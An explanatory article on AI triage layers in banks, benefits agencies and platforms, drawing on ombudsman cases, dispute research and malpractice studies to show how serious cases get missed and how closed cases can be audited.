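# AI triage layers: which problems reach human overseers, and how to audit the rest

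## What an AI triage layer does and what its overseers cannot see

An AI triage layer is an AI system that receives cases first and decides which ones go to a person. A case is anything the layer judges: a complaint, a conversation, an incident report, or a record of what an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) did. Banks, benefits agencies and social media platforms run such layers, most visibly as chatbots and automated phone lines. Escalating a case means passing it to a human reviewer. A closed case is one that no person sees before the layer ends it or the user abandons it.

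On 25 September 2023 a chatbot at the British bank NatWest closed a case in this sense. *DRN-4835349*, a 2024 decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK financial firms and their customers, describes what happened. The customer, Mr H, has a disability and sometimes needs a person at the bank to help him manage his account. He asked the chatbot how to add a QR code to his wallet, rephrased the question several times and got no answer. He then typed that he wanted to make a complaint. The chatbot recognised this and asked some questions, but the chat went in circles, and the chatbot failed to recognise his request for a senior manager and a human being. Mr H left the chat after it had logged no complaint and offered him no other route.

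Three days later Mr H tried again. He chose "account opening query" from a menu, although that was not his problem, and a human agent contacted him within minutes. He gave the staff the same basic information he had given the chatbot, which was enough for them to log a complaint. The ombudsman upheld his case, found that the bank should have logged the complaint on the first day, and raised his compensation to £300.

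### From intake to outcome

A triage layer works in four steps. At intake, it receives the user's words, menu choices or records, along with any account data the organisation attaches. It then classifies the case, for instance as an "account opening query", or scores it, for instance by estimating the probability that it needs a person. Next, it compares the result with a threshold, the score or rule used to decide whether to escalate. Finally, it replies, closes the case or escalates it. A reply may start the process again.

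In simple systems, the rule is a list of words. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described this design in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023). Rule-based chatbots, it said, follow a decision tree or look for keywords that trigger preset replies, so they may recognize a dispute only if the customer happens to use the right words. NatWest similarly told the ombudsman's investigator that its chatbot responds only to specific wording. That wording included "account opening query" but not Mr H's request for a human.

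The Lending Standards Board, which oversees voluntary standards for UK lenders, found similar gaps when it sent mystery shoppers to ten banks and lenders. Its report *Customer outcomes in digital communication journeys* (2025) illustrates one exchange in which a customer writes that he has lost his job and may struggle to make this month's payment. The chatbot asks him to try a few key words, such as "make a payment". One shopper had to rephrase a question or pick from a list eight times before the chatbot offered a live agent.

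Newer chatbots run on large language models, which cope far better with free wording, but they can still fail to transfer a customer to a person. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes the case of Amy Pollick, a PayPal customer whose account hackers had emptied that July. PayPal's assistant, which introduced itself as generative AI, told her that it could not process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes", and the assistant repeated the offer. This happened four times. The piece is an opinion column and gives only the customer's side, but in the failure it describes, the assistant correctly classified the case as one for a human and the transfer did not happen, so a test of the classifier alone would have recorded a success.

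### Cases people bring and signals nobody brings

Pollick and Mr H each brought a problem to a company. People also bring problems to large organizations when they dispute a benefits payment, contest a health insurer's refusal or appeal against a ban from a social network. The Social Security Administration, the US agency that pays retirement and disability benefits, runs one of the largest current triage systems. Its call routing and voice recognition handled 40 percent of calls to its national number in fiscal year 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), which relays the agency's own statement. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes John McGing, who called in 2025 to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later claw back from his son. The bot gave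 him canned answers to more general questions. He reached an agent only when the bot, in his words, "glitched or whatever".

Other cases start with an automated signal, such as a bank's fraud software flagging a payment or a monitoring program flagging a line in an AI agent's log. Social Security has a layer for such signals too. Since April 2025, an automated analysis has checked requests to change the account that receives a benefit, and if it detects an anomaly, the beneficiary must prove their identity in person. The agency expected this to affect about 5.8 million people and cost nearly $1.2 billion, mostly in staff time. KFF Health News describes a false alarm in which a woman's bank changed its routing number and Social Security stopped paying her. She borrowed from her family until she could get to a field office 30 minutes away and resolve the problem.

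That error came to light because it hurt someone who knew whom to ask. If the analysis lets a fraudulent change through, nobody gets in touch until the beneficiary notices that the money is missing. If an AI agent exceeds its permissions and the monitor doesn't flag the record, there may be nobody outside the system who knows there is anything to report. Complaints have a weaker version of the same problem, since they arrive only after someone has noticed a harm, held someone responsible and asked for a remedy. Dispute researchers call these steps naming, blaming and claiming.

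### The arithmetic of an example desk

An invented firm's complaint desk illustrates the blind spot with numbers. The firm has 500,000 customers, of whom 10,000 suffer some harm in a given month. That month it receives 100,000 contacts, of which 2,080 are serious, meaning that a competent reviewer with the full record would say they needed a person. The firm's AI escalates 4,000 contacts and closes the rest.

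| | Serious | Not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 1,600 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Closed | 480 | 95,520 | 96,000 |
| Total | 2,080 | 97,920 | 100,000 |

The desk's base rate, the share of all cases received that are serious, is 2.1 percent (2,080 / 100,000). The layer's precision, the share of escalated cases that are serious, is 40 percent (1,600 / 4,000). Its recall, the share of serious cases that it escalates, is 77 percent (1,600 / 2,080). The 480 serious cases that the layer closed are its misses.

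Accuracy is of little use here because so few contacts are serious. The layer sorts 97,120 of the 100,000 contacts correctly, an accuracy of 97.1 percent. A layer that closed every contact would score higher, at 97.9 percent, because 97,920 of them are not serious, but its recall would be zero.

Now suppose the firm's reviewers see only the 4,000 escalated cases, as reviewers ordinarily do. They read them, find 1,600 serious ones and calculate precision exactly. Recall is 1,600 / (1,600 + M), where M is the number of misses, all of which are among the 96,000 cases they have not read. With 480 misses, recall is 77 percent. With 6,400 it would be 20 percent, but the reviewers would still see the same 4,000 cases, 1,600 of them serious. Based on those cases alone, M could be anything from 0 to 96,000, which puts recall somewhere between 100 percent and 1.6 percent. To narrow that range, people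 have to read a random sample of closed cases.

These reviewers see the needless escalations but not the missed cases, so their feedback also favors escalating less. Six in ten of the cases that reach them did not need their review, and they will reasonably complain that the AI escalates too much. If the firm responds by making the layer stricter, precision will probably rise and the queue will certainly shrink, but the reviewers will not see any additional misses.

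### Missing records and flattering figures

An auditor can read closed cases only if the organisation kept them. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5841033*, decided in early 2026, a Santander customer complained that neither the bank's chatbot nor its automated phone line would put him through to anyone. The ombudsman would normally have checked the chat transcript and the call recording, but Santander had neither. It records automated calls only once the system transfers them to an agent, and it keeps a chat only if the customer logged in first. The ombudsman accepted the customer's account but rejected the complaint, partly because the customer had hung up after about three and a half minutes and would probably have reached an agent had he waited. Because Santander does not record calls that never reach an agent, an auditor with full access to the bank's files still could not measure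 how often the phone line failed to transfer callers who needed one.

Managers and the public usually see figures on speed and completion instead. The Social Security Administration (2026) reported that technology now allows 90 percent of calls to be "resolved via self-service or convenient callbacks", a measure that counts a callback as a resolution. The agency's waiting times show that such figures can differ widely from what callers experience. For June 2025 its average speed of answer was 13.3 minutes, while callers who stayed on the line for an agent waited 64.5 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The inspector general's audit explains much of the gap. The agency counts a caller who accepts a callback as having waited zero minutes, according to Fox News' *OIG report shows major turnaround*. Neither number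 measures recall, and a triage layer could improve both while closing a larger number of serious cases.

### The case for having a layer

No staff could read everything that agencies now receive. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million the year before (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). Most concerned credit reports, and the Bureau attributes part of the growth to AI tools that file complaints on consumers' behalf. At Social Security, automated systems handled nearly 2.9 million calls a month in fiscal 2025, up from about 300,000 a year earlier. Without some filter, help would go to whoever could wait longest, which is probably a worse form of triage.

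Triage layers are also fast. Social Security's average speed of answer fell from 28 minutes in fiscal 2024 to 5.6 minutes in fiscal 2026. Part of that drop reflects how the agency counts callbacks, but a person who wants a replacement card still benefits from not queuing behind someone with a disputed overpayment. Chatbots also answer at any hour and cost less. The CFPB cites a saving of about $0.70 per interaction, though that figure comes from a 2017 market forecast.

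Consistency is a more mixed advantage. A layer applies one rule to everybody, while call centre staff each apply their own. But if the rule has a gap, the layer will miss the same problem for every customer who words it the same way. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also claims greater accuracy. A spokesman told reporters that its new moderation tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations. These figures are Meta's own, and it is hard to tell from an average which users the remaining mistakes affect. The Next Web (2026) contrasts Meta's claim with a petition in which more than 60,000 users ask the company to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

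The best argument for AI layers may be the poor record of the people they replace. Once Mr H's complaint reached NatWest's staff, they took until 19 October to acknowledge it, never looked at the chat he was complaining about and didn't answer his question about the QR code. An agent promised to call him but never called. At Instagram, a human moderator double-checked a user's ban and upheld it, but the company later restored the account and apologised, according to BBC reporting quoted by the technology news site Slashdot.

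In a rare side-by-side comparison by the Lending Standards Board's mystery shoppers, 73 percent of those who chatted with a human agent felt that the agent picked up signs of financial difficulty, compared with 57 percent of those who used a chatbot. For signs of vulnerability, the figures were 50 and 31 percent. By these accounts, even the human agents missed half of the vulnerability. The figures reflect the impressions of 190 shoppers, most of whom rated their confidence with technology at ten out of ten, so less confident customers may well fare worse with chatbots. An AI layer should be judged against human performance rather than perfect recall, and a bank that never measured its call centre's recall cannot tell whether its chatbot made things worse.

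### The CFPB's warning and what followed

The CFPB set out the case against bank chatbots in a 2023 report. At the time, all ten of the largest US commercial banks used them, and about 37 percent of the population had dealt with one in the previous year. The report popularised the phrase "doom loops" for chats that go in circles without letting the customer reach a person. It quoted someone who had received a debt collection notice from a company where they had no account, and the company's chat kept sending them to the login page. The report also warned that a chatbot may fail to recognise that a customer is invoking a right under federal law, in which case the bank may be breaking that law. Its main evidence was complaints from people persistent enough to reach a regulator, which show what happens to customers when a chatbot misses a problem but not how often it happens.

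For a while policy moved in the direction of the report. In August 2024 the White House promised, in *Biden-Harris Administration Launches New Effort to Crack Down on Everyday Headaches* (2024), that the CFPB would start work on a rule letting customers reach a human by pressing a single button, and that it would issue rules or guidance on bank chatbots. Elliott writes that the Bureau never proposed the button rule. After the change of administration, the Bureau's new leadership fired scores of employees, tried to fire hundreds more, and closed or halted investigations (Mogilnicki, Patterson and Stein, *Funding Haze And Deregulatory Pursuits*, 2026). The CFPB now labels its press release for the 2023 report as archived content that may be outdated. Some states have gone the other way. From January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer using a chatbot to a person within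 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

In June 2026 the Bureau also added identity checks to its complaint portal, along with notices telling consumers to take credit-report disputes to the reporting agencies first. It is considering a response category that would let those agencies send back complaints from people who did not go to them first. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB announces major overhaul of consumer complaint system* (2026) reports that the Bureau blames the surge in complaints on credit repair firms, influencers and automated filing, and says the volume has made the data less useful. The article also reports that the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, attributes the surge to real errors in credit reports and says the extra steps will lead people with genuine grievances to give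 up.

In August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing the written narratives in its complaint database, saying they were unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative of customers' experience. This is a fair statistical criticism, and it applies equally to the 2023 report, which drew its customers' accounts from that database. The older narratives remain available in the Bureau's freedom-of-information reading room, but researchers outside the Bureau no longer have a routine way to read new ones.

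## What dispute research found about which grievances survive

Complaint files, published or not, cover only the people who complained. Sociologists of law met the same limit when they studied courts, because people who never sue leave no lawsuit to examine. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981) proposed starting with someone who has been harmed and following that person toward the institution. They argued that most cases disappear well before they get there, so a theory built only on the cases that arrive would be like a theory of politics built on voting patterns, when most people do not vote in most elections.

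### Naming, blaming and claiming

Felstiner and colleagues take their examples mostly from illness. In one, a population lives downwind of a nuclear test site. Some people there have cancer from the radiation, and some of them don't know they are sick. Felstiner and colleagues call an injury that its victim has not noticed an "unperceived injurious experience", or "unPIE". Once the victim notices it, it becomes a "perceived injurious experience", or "PIE".

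Naming is the step when a person says to herself that something has injured her. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a basis for compensation, only when they stopped taking this for granted. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that naming matters more than any later step, because how much people in a society dispute may depend mainly on what they see as an injury.

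Blaming turns a perceived injury into a grievance. The shipyard worker takes this step when he holds his employer or the insulation manufacturer responsible. He must also believe that something could be done about the injury, however unlikely that is in practice. Complaining about the weather is not a grievance in this sense, because nobody is at fault.

Claiming means taking the grievance to the party held responsible and asking for a remedy. Many grievances get no further than being told to a friend, which does not count as a claim. A claim becomes a dispute when the other party rejects all or part of it. The rejection need not be explicit. A compromise offer is a partial rejection, and so is a delay that the claimant reads as resistance. By this definition Mr H, the NatWest customer whose chatbot went in circles, arguably had a dispute with his bank on the first day, although the bank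 had not yet logged a complaint.

Felstiner and colleagues describe every stage as subjective, unstable, reactive, complicated and incomplete, and they mean something specific by each word.

- **Subjective:** a case can change without anyone doing anything visible. After talking to a lawyer, someone decides that her opponent acted in bad faith and was not just mistaken. The dispute is now a different one, and neither the lawyer nor the opponent need know.
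- **Unstable:** feelings can change repeatedly, and a person's understanding of past events changes with them.
- **Reactive:** people define their grievances in response to what opponents, officials, friends and relatives say and expect.
- **Complicated:** memories are faulty, norms are uncertain and aims conflict. A driver who has injured someone may at times want to play down his fault. At other times, if he is well insured and feels sorry for the victim, he may want to exaggerate it.
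- **Incomplete:** disputes seldom close for good. A formal decision labels somebody the loser, which can be a fresh grievance.

The instability of grievances is a particular problem for anyone who reads complaint files. A customer may leave a chat satisfied, then talk to a neighbour a week later and conclude that the firm cheated her. The system's "resolved" label would then be wrong, even though it was accurate when the chat ended.

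### What moves a case on or stops it

Whether a grievance survives depends in large part on whom people blame. Those who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury, and less likely to voice a grievance if they do. Past experience also matters. Among new members of a prepaid legal plan, those who had consulted a lawyer before were more likely to use the plan. The relationship between the parties matters too, including their relative status and how much the injured person would lose by ending it.

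Other people can change what a person feels entitled to. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme on which a woman told how police strip-searched her during a routine traffic citation and how she won damages. Hundreds of women then phoned the station with similar stories. They already knew what had happened to them, but the broadcast seems to have turned their shame into outrage, and it showed them that a claim could succeed. Tenants' associations and unions can have a similar effect, and may turn one person's grievance into a collective one.

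Professionals can encourage people to pursue a dispute or discourage them. The sociologist Stewart Macaulay found that lawyers typically talked consumers out of their claims by persuading them that the problem was not serious, had no remedy or was not worth pursuing. Some did not want to offend local businesses that might become clients. Some divorce lawyers recommended litigation that earned them a substantial fee rather than difficult and unprofitable talks about reconciliation. Public agencies may discourage disputes when short of staff, or favour the kinds that bring them prestige. A few organisations seek out grievances against themselves, such as a retailer that asks buyers whether anything is wrong.

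An AI triage layer can also influence grievances, because people revise them in response to the replies they get, and the layer's reply is often the first. If a customer reports a missing payment and the chatbot sends back instructions for checking her own settings, she may well conclude that the mistake was hers. The layer has then changed her grievance as well as sorting it, and it may also reword the case before a reviewer sees it.

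### A survey of five thousand households

Miller and Sarat's *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (1981), in the same issue of the *Law & Society Review*, provides numbers for the later stages. In January 1980, interviewers telephoned about 1,000 randomly selected households in each of five federal court districts, from South Carolina to central California. They asked whether anyone in the household had experienced any of 33 kinds of problem in the past three years. Most problems counted only if they involved at least $1,000, roughly $4,000 today. The interviewers saved follow-up questions for the end of the list so that respondents would not learn that each "yes" made the call longer.

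About 42 percent of households reported at least one such grievance. For grievances that had ended, interviewers asked whether the household had sought redress and what the result was. Miller and Sarat counted a claim as a dispute if the parties never agreed, or agreed only after some difficulty. The table gives their results per 1,000 grievances. Torts are wrongs such as a car accident that someone else caused.

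| | All grievances | Torts | Discrimination | Post-divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grievances | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims | 718 | 857 | 294 | 879 |
| Disputes | 449 | 201 | 216 | 765 |
| Disputes involving a lawyer | 103 | 116 | 29 | 588 |
| Court filings | 50 | 38 | 8 | 451 |

The first column, drawn as stacked bars, forms the "dispute pyramid" that later researchers adopted. The pyramid narrows partly because some people get what they ask for. Only 201 of the 857 tort claims became disputes, mostly because an insurer paid. The original paper understated how well these claimants did. Miller (1983) explained in *Erratum for "Grievances, Claims, and Disputes"* that a programming error had swapped full and partial recoveries for tort claims. The corrected figures show that 85 percent of tort claimants got everything they asked for. The counts in the table are unaffected.

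People drop discrimination grievances much earlier and for worse reasons. Of those who believed they had suffered discrimination in work, school or housing, only 29.4 percent asked for a remedy. Another 26.6 percent complained without asking for one. Miller and Sarat offer several explanations. Someone refused a job needs another job more urgently than a ruling, and may not want to work for that employer anyway. People who complain risk a reputation as troublemakers even if they win. Some blame themselves, and others are unsure whether the law covers what happened. All five districts had inexpensive agencies for such complaints, but earlier research had found them inefficient and ineffective. Of the people who made a claim, 58 percent got nothing.

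People who had experienced discrimination before were an estimated 18 percentage points less likely to make a claim this time. If the earlier episode had led to an open disagreement, however, they were more likely to claim. Miller and Sarat suggest that people learn from repeated discrimination that nothing can be done. If so, an organisation that handles one kind of complaint badly will eventually receive fewer of them, and its managers may mistake the decline for an improvement.

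The type of problem predicted whether people made a claim far better than the type of household did. Knowing income, education and other background characteristics reduced the errors in Miller and Sarat's predictions by only 1.9 percent. Adding previous experience, the type of problem and the type of opponent raised the reduction to 24 percent. Herbert Kritzer's research is consistent with this. He found that rates of claims, disputes, lawyer use and court action are quite similar across countries for similar problems, according to *Kritzer on Complaining & Claiming*, a post on the dispute-resolution blog Indisputably.

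Income and race still matter somewhat. With the other factors held constant, households earning over $30,000 were about 20 percentage points more likely to make a claim than those earning under $10,000. Black households were less likely than white ones to claim over consumer problems and accidents but more likely to claim over discrimination. An average across all problems would hide this pattern.

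The survey counts only injuries that respondents had already noticed and blamed on somebody, and Miller and Sarat say they could not separate those two steps. They also missed households without telephones and relied on one person to report for each household. The $1,000 floor matters most for anyone applying the figures to customer service. In seven earlier studies that Miller and Sarat tabulated, the share of people who made a claim ranged from 87 percent for car accidents in New York to 33 percent for consumer problems in 34 cities, and a bank's chatbot probably gets more consumer problems.

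Miller and Sarat concluded that Americans readily seek redress when the stakes are substantial. Felstiner and colleagues thought Americans were slow to perceive injuries and reluctant to make claims. Austin Sarat co-wrote both papers. The two views are compatible if most unclaimed harms never become grievances. To check that, researchers need a list of harms that doesn't depend on victims noticing them.

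### Medical injuries and malpractice claims

Hospital records contain such a list, though they aren't kept for that purpose. As part of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, matched the records of a random sample of 31,429 patients hospitalised in New York State in 1984 with malpractice claims from across the state. Reviewers had judged from the same records that negligent care had injured 280 of the patients. Eight of the 280 had filed a claim. Weighted to represent the whole state, the share who filed was 1.53 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 0 to 3.2 percent).

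Localio and colleagues estimated 27,179 negligent injuries statewide against 3,570 claims, a ratio of 7.6 to 1. Concluding that about one victim in eight makes a claim would overstate the rate, because most of the claims in their sample came from patients whom the reviewers did not consider negligently injured. Nearly all the negligent injuries led to no claim. An organisation that compares its number of complaints with its estimated number of harms can likewise overestimate how many harms lead to complaints.

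Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, repeated the exercise with 14,700 hospital records from 1992, in two states where malpractice was less politically contentious. Their counts can be arranged in the same kind of table as the example desk's.

| | Claimed | Did not claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent injury | 4 | 157 | 161 |
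| No negligent injury | 14 | 14,525 | 14,539 |
| Total | 18 | 14,682 | 14,700 |

Malpractice claims detected negligence with a recall of 2.5 percent (4 of 161 negligently injured patients claimed) and a precision of 22 percent (4 of 18 claims involved negligence). Negligently injured patients were still about 26 times likelier to claim than other patients in the sample (2.5 percent against 0.1 percent), so complaints may be well worth reading even when most of them are wrong. Most claims lacked negligence because patients without a negligent injury outnumbered the others by 90 to 1. *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem* (Mello and Hemenway, 2004) compares this with screening for a rare disease, where even a good test produces many false positives.

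In Colorado, Studdert and colleagues also compared 109 negligently injured patients who had not claimed with 256 people who had. Those who had not claimed were on average 19 years older. Their odds of being 75 or over were seven times as high, and their odds of being on Medicaid, public insurance for the poor, were 3.6 times as high. The researchers suggest that such patients may have trouble finding a lawyer. Many of the 256 claimants had probably not suffered negligent care, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that an organisation relying on claims will hear least from its oldest and poorest patients.

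Matching records to claims doesn't show at what stage the other patients dropped out. Some may never have learned that their treatment went wrong. Others may have known but blamed no one, or blamed the doctor but did not pursue it.

The Harvard finding about how few injured patients file claims also deserves more trust than the finding about how many claims are valid. *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions* (2005) accepts that the vast majority of people injured by substandard care file no claim, but argues that the study was never designed or powered to judge whether claims are valid. Physicians had to reconsider their opinion if they found negligence, but not if they found none. The Harvard team's report to the state noted that 17 claims were close calls. Counting them as negligent would have raised the share of claims with negligence from 17 percent to about half.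 The finding that most claims lacked negligence therefore depends heavily on how the reviewers treated doubtful cases, as will the results of any audit that asks reviewers whether a closed case was serious.

### From pyramid to tree

In the pyramid, grievances move up from the bottom, a few reach a court at the top, and the rest seem to have failed on the way. Albiston, Edelman and Milligan object to this picture in *The Dispute Tree and the Legal Forest* (2014) and propose a tree with many branches, some legal and some not. One grievance may grow along several branches at once or double back, and a branch may bear fruit or wither. The trees stand in forests, meaning surroundings that help or stunt them. A private organisation may govern a forest just as a state does.

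Evidence on how people settle problems supports the tree. Barendrecht (2026), in *Alternative Dispute Resolution*, reports from surveys of legal needs that formal mediation and arbitration conclude only about 1.6 percent of justice problems worldwide. Negotiated agreement is by far the most common way to resolve them. The top of the pyramid is also misleading because many lawsuits contain no real dispute, as David Trubek points out in *The Construction and Deconstruction of a Disputes-Focused Approach*, an afterword to the 1981 papers. In an uncontested divorce, the couple have already agreed but go to court because the law requires a judge's endorsement. So a researcher who counts court filings as surviving grievances will include some cases with nothing left to resolve and miss many grievances that ended well elsewhere.

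A customer who abandons a chat with an AI layer may have pursued her grievance elsewhere, by visiting a branch, reversing the charge through her card company or writing to an ombudsman. If she did all three while the chat was still open, one harm appears as four cases in four systems. An auditor has to look outside the layer's records to find out what became of closed cases.

The tree is better as a description than as a measuring tool, because an auditor who uses it still has to decide which branches to count. With a pyramid, the auditor at least knows which two numbers to divide. An auditor checking a triage layer can compromise by still counting losses at each stage but also recording where else a case could have gone.

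### Uncountable harms and healthy attrition

Some sociologists doubted that the earliest stages of disputes were worth studying. In *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, a commentary published alongside the 1981 papers, FitzGerald and Dickins note the criticism that this research had become a sociology of "life", or something like a search for quasars. A researcher has little to observe if nobody has noticed a harm.

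Felstiner and colleagues conceded much of this. A census of unperceived injuries needs a definition of injury, and whoever supplies it will include experiences that others would not. Asking people about their symptoms may also change what they notice. But they suggested two ways around the problem. A researcher can sometimes find the harm in documents, for instance by reading house buyers' loan contracts for unfair terms. She can also work from known rates. Suppose that 30 percent of people exposed to some level of radiation will develop cancer, but only 10 percent of an exposed group know they are sick. If those who know are better educated than the rest, and education does not affect who gets cancer, then education probably helps people notice the disease. The researcher can infer this without identifying any undiagnosed patients. The hospital studies later showed that searching documents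 can work on a large scale, at least where someone keeps detailed records.

A harder objection is that much attrition may be good. People drop trivial grievances, cool down or learn they were mistaken, and pursuing every grievance would be unpleasant and expensive. Felstiner and colleagues accept that recognition and action "may not be appropriate or desirable in every instance", though they still want lower barriers. Miller and Sarat could not say how many of the grievances they studied would have been upheld by a court.

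The Utah and Colorado figures offer a partial test of whether attrition mostly weeds out small matters. If it did, badly hurt patients would claim far more often than others. Patients with minor injuries were much more likely to stay silent, but even when negligence had caused significant or major disability, the chance of a claim was only 3.8 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for negligent injuries of all kinds. Some of that attrition was surely desirable, but it is hard to see how all of it could be, since the old and the poor were disproportionately among those who did not claim. Likewise, a triage layer ought to close most cases, but its closure rate alone does not show whether it is closing the right ones.

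### What carries over to an AI layer

The percentages do not transfer to AI triage layers, because they come from American households in 1980 and hospital patients in 1984 and 1992, when making a claim was slower. AI tools that draft and file complaints have since made claiming easier, and the CFPB partly blames them for its surge in complaints. These tools may do little for people who have not noticed a harm.

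The method transfers better, and a triage layer can improve on it. Felstiner and colleagues complained that researchers usually interviewed people after a dispute was over, when the outcome had coloured their memories. Without a record of the original problem, nobody could tell how far the result differed from what the person first wanted. A triage layer can log the customer's first words, every reply and when she left, for every case it closes. Researchers in 1981 had no such record for dropped grievances. The organisation must choose to keep the log, which Santander did not do for callers who never reached an agent. Even a full log shows only that a customer left, so the reason has to come from another source.

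A log also begins at first contact, when most of the attrition may already have happened. If each of the example desk's 2,080 serious contacts comes from a different one of its 10,000 harmed customers, the other 7,920 never brought a serious case. A flawless AI would send 480 more cases to a person but wouldn't help those 7,920, although some of them will have suffered only trivial harms or settled the matter elsewhere. Felstiner and colleagues made a similar point about "access to justice" reforms such as small claims courts and waived court fees. These reforms help people who have already turned an injury into a dispute. Because those people tend to be better off, the reforms may widen the gap they were supposed to close.

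An AI system can act before anyone has named the harm, which courts and complaint desks mostly cannot do. Social Security's check on bank account changes can stop a fraud before the beneficiary misses a payment. A firm could similarly search its billing records for overcharges and refund them without being asked. In principle, this would help the people who never claim.

It also means that the organisation, not the person affected, defines what counts as a harm. The woman whose payments Social Security stopped by mistake was harmed by the protective check itself. An automated signal also has no claimant behind it to try again, as Mr H did after the chatbot failed him.

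## Listing every point where a case can drop out

An auditor checking a triage layer starts by listing every point where a case can end before someone with the power to act has decided on it. The AI layer is only one of them. Some cases end earlier because customers don't notice a harm or don't report it, and others end later when staff set an escalated case aside. The table lists seven points for a firm's complaint desk.

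| Where the case ends | What to count | Which record holds the count | Who owns the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm unnoticed | Harmed customers who don't know it | Billing, payment and fault records, checked against a survey | The product team that decides what to tell customers |
| Not blamed on the firm | Customers who noticed but blamed themselves or someone else | Customer survey | Whoever writes the error messages, help pages and stock replies |
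| Not raised | Customers who blamed the firm but never contacted it | Customer survey, plus visits to the contact page that led to no contact | Whoever chooses the contact routes and opening hours |
| Abandoned in the chat | Chats and calls that ended with no confirmed answer and no transfer | Session logs, including those of customers who never logged in | The chatbot's designer or supplier |
| Closed by the AI | Cases below the threshold, by category | Classifier log, with the score and the threshold in force | Whoever signs off the threshold |
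| Downgraded in a queue | Escalated cases that lost priority or expired unread | Queue history, since the current status hides earlier changes | The operations manager |
| Stopped by a human tier | Cases that a reviewer wanted to pass on but that went no further | Each reviewer's recommendation, the final decision and who made it | Legal, policy or risk managers |

The same list works for a monitor that reads AI agents' logs, except that the first three rows become one row for actions that nobody recorded.

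### Filling in the table

The auditor should follow real cases, because process diagrams show how the designers expected cases to move. She can also send in test contacts and note where each one stops. This helps her find timeouts, queues that delete old items, and other exits that diagrams tend to leave out. She should count transfers offered and transfers completed separately, because an offered transfer may not happen. PayPal's assistant, for example, offered four times to transfer Amy Pollick to a person without connecting her to one.

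Each case needs a single identifier from first contact to final decision. Unless NatWest links Mr H's failed chat to his second attempt three days later, its records will show an abandoned chat and an unrelated question about opening an account.

The number of cases entering each stage should then equal the number that move to the next one, end there or are still waiting. The example desk passes this check at the AI layer, where 4,000 escalated and 96,000 closed cases make 100,000. But the 96,000 include both chats that customers abandoned and cases that the AI closed, so the desk cannot tell how its 480 misses divide between the two. It needs to know this to choose a remedy, because abandoned chats call for a clearer way to reach a person, while cases closed by the AI may call for a lower escalation threshold.

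Some cells will have no data, such as the fourth row for Santander's unrecorded automated calls. The auditor should write "unknown" there, because readers would take a zero to mean that no callers gave up. The first three rows need surveys and other outside evidence.

Finding the owner of a rule can be harder than finding the count. A supplier may have set a chat's timeout years ago, and the firm's staff may not know they can change it. The last two rows are easy to forget because the layer has already escalated the case by then and counts its work as done in its own statistics.

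### How the losses compound

Suppose that 65 percent of the example desk's 10,000 harmed customers notice the harm, 64 percent of those blame the firm, and half of those contact it. The AI then escalates 77 percent of the cases they bring.

| | Share who continue | Customers remaining | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | | 10,000 | |
| Notice the harm | 65% | 6,500 | 3,500 |
| Blame the firm | 64% | 4,160 | 2,340 |
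| Contact the firm | 50% | 2,080 | 2,080 |
| Case escalated by the AI | 77% | 1,600 | 480 |

People see only 16 percent of the harms (0.65 × 0.64 × 0.50 × 0.77), even though none of these rates looks disastrous by itself. A perfect AI layer, one that escalated all 2,080 serious cases, would raise that to 21 percent. The firm could do equally well with its present AI if 65 percent of the customers who blame it got in touch, up from 50 percent. It would then receive 2,704 serious cases, and the AI would escalate 2,080 of them.

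The calculation assumes that each harmed customer who gets in touch brings one serious case and that the rates are independent, which they probably aren't. Customers who learn of a harm only because the firm alerts them may be less inclined to complain than those who notice it themselves. The result also depends heavily on the type of harm. In Miller and Sarat's survey of American households, the share of grievances that people took to the other party ranged from 29 percent for discrimination to 88 percent for problems after a divorce. Replacing the desk's 50 percent with those figures changes the share of harms seen to 9 percent and 28 percent, respectively.

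The AI accounts for only 480 of the 8,400 harms that people never see, or about 6 percent. That small share is a weak reason for a firm to conclude that its AI hardly matters, because those 480 customers did everything the process required and the firm already has their messages. They are also the easiest group to find, since the firm would have to seek out the other 7,920, who have not contacted it.

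The calculation also assumes that every escalated case gets a proper decision. If reviewers wrongly dropped one in ten of the 1,600 escalated cases, the share of harms that got a proper decision would fall to 14 percent.

### Abandoned chats that count as successes

Managers often judge an automated system by its containment rate, the share of contacts it finishes without passing them to staff. A related measure, deflection, counts contacts the system keeps away from staff, for instance by sending people to a help page. Neither measure distinguishes a customer who got an answer from one who gave up.

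Mr H's first chat would count as contained, since he left without reaching anyone. So would the call from the Santander customer who hung up. The measure can give perverse results. John McGing's call to Social Security would count against containment because he reached an agent, which happened only because the bot glitched. If he had hung up after the canned answers, the call would have counted as a success.

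Social Security's headline figure of 90 percent of calls "resolved" has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show how the agency counts callers who give up on the automated menu.

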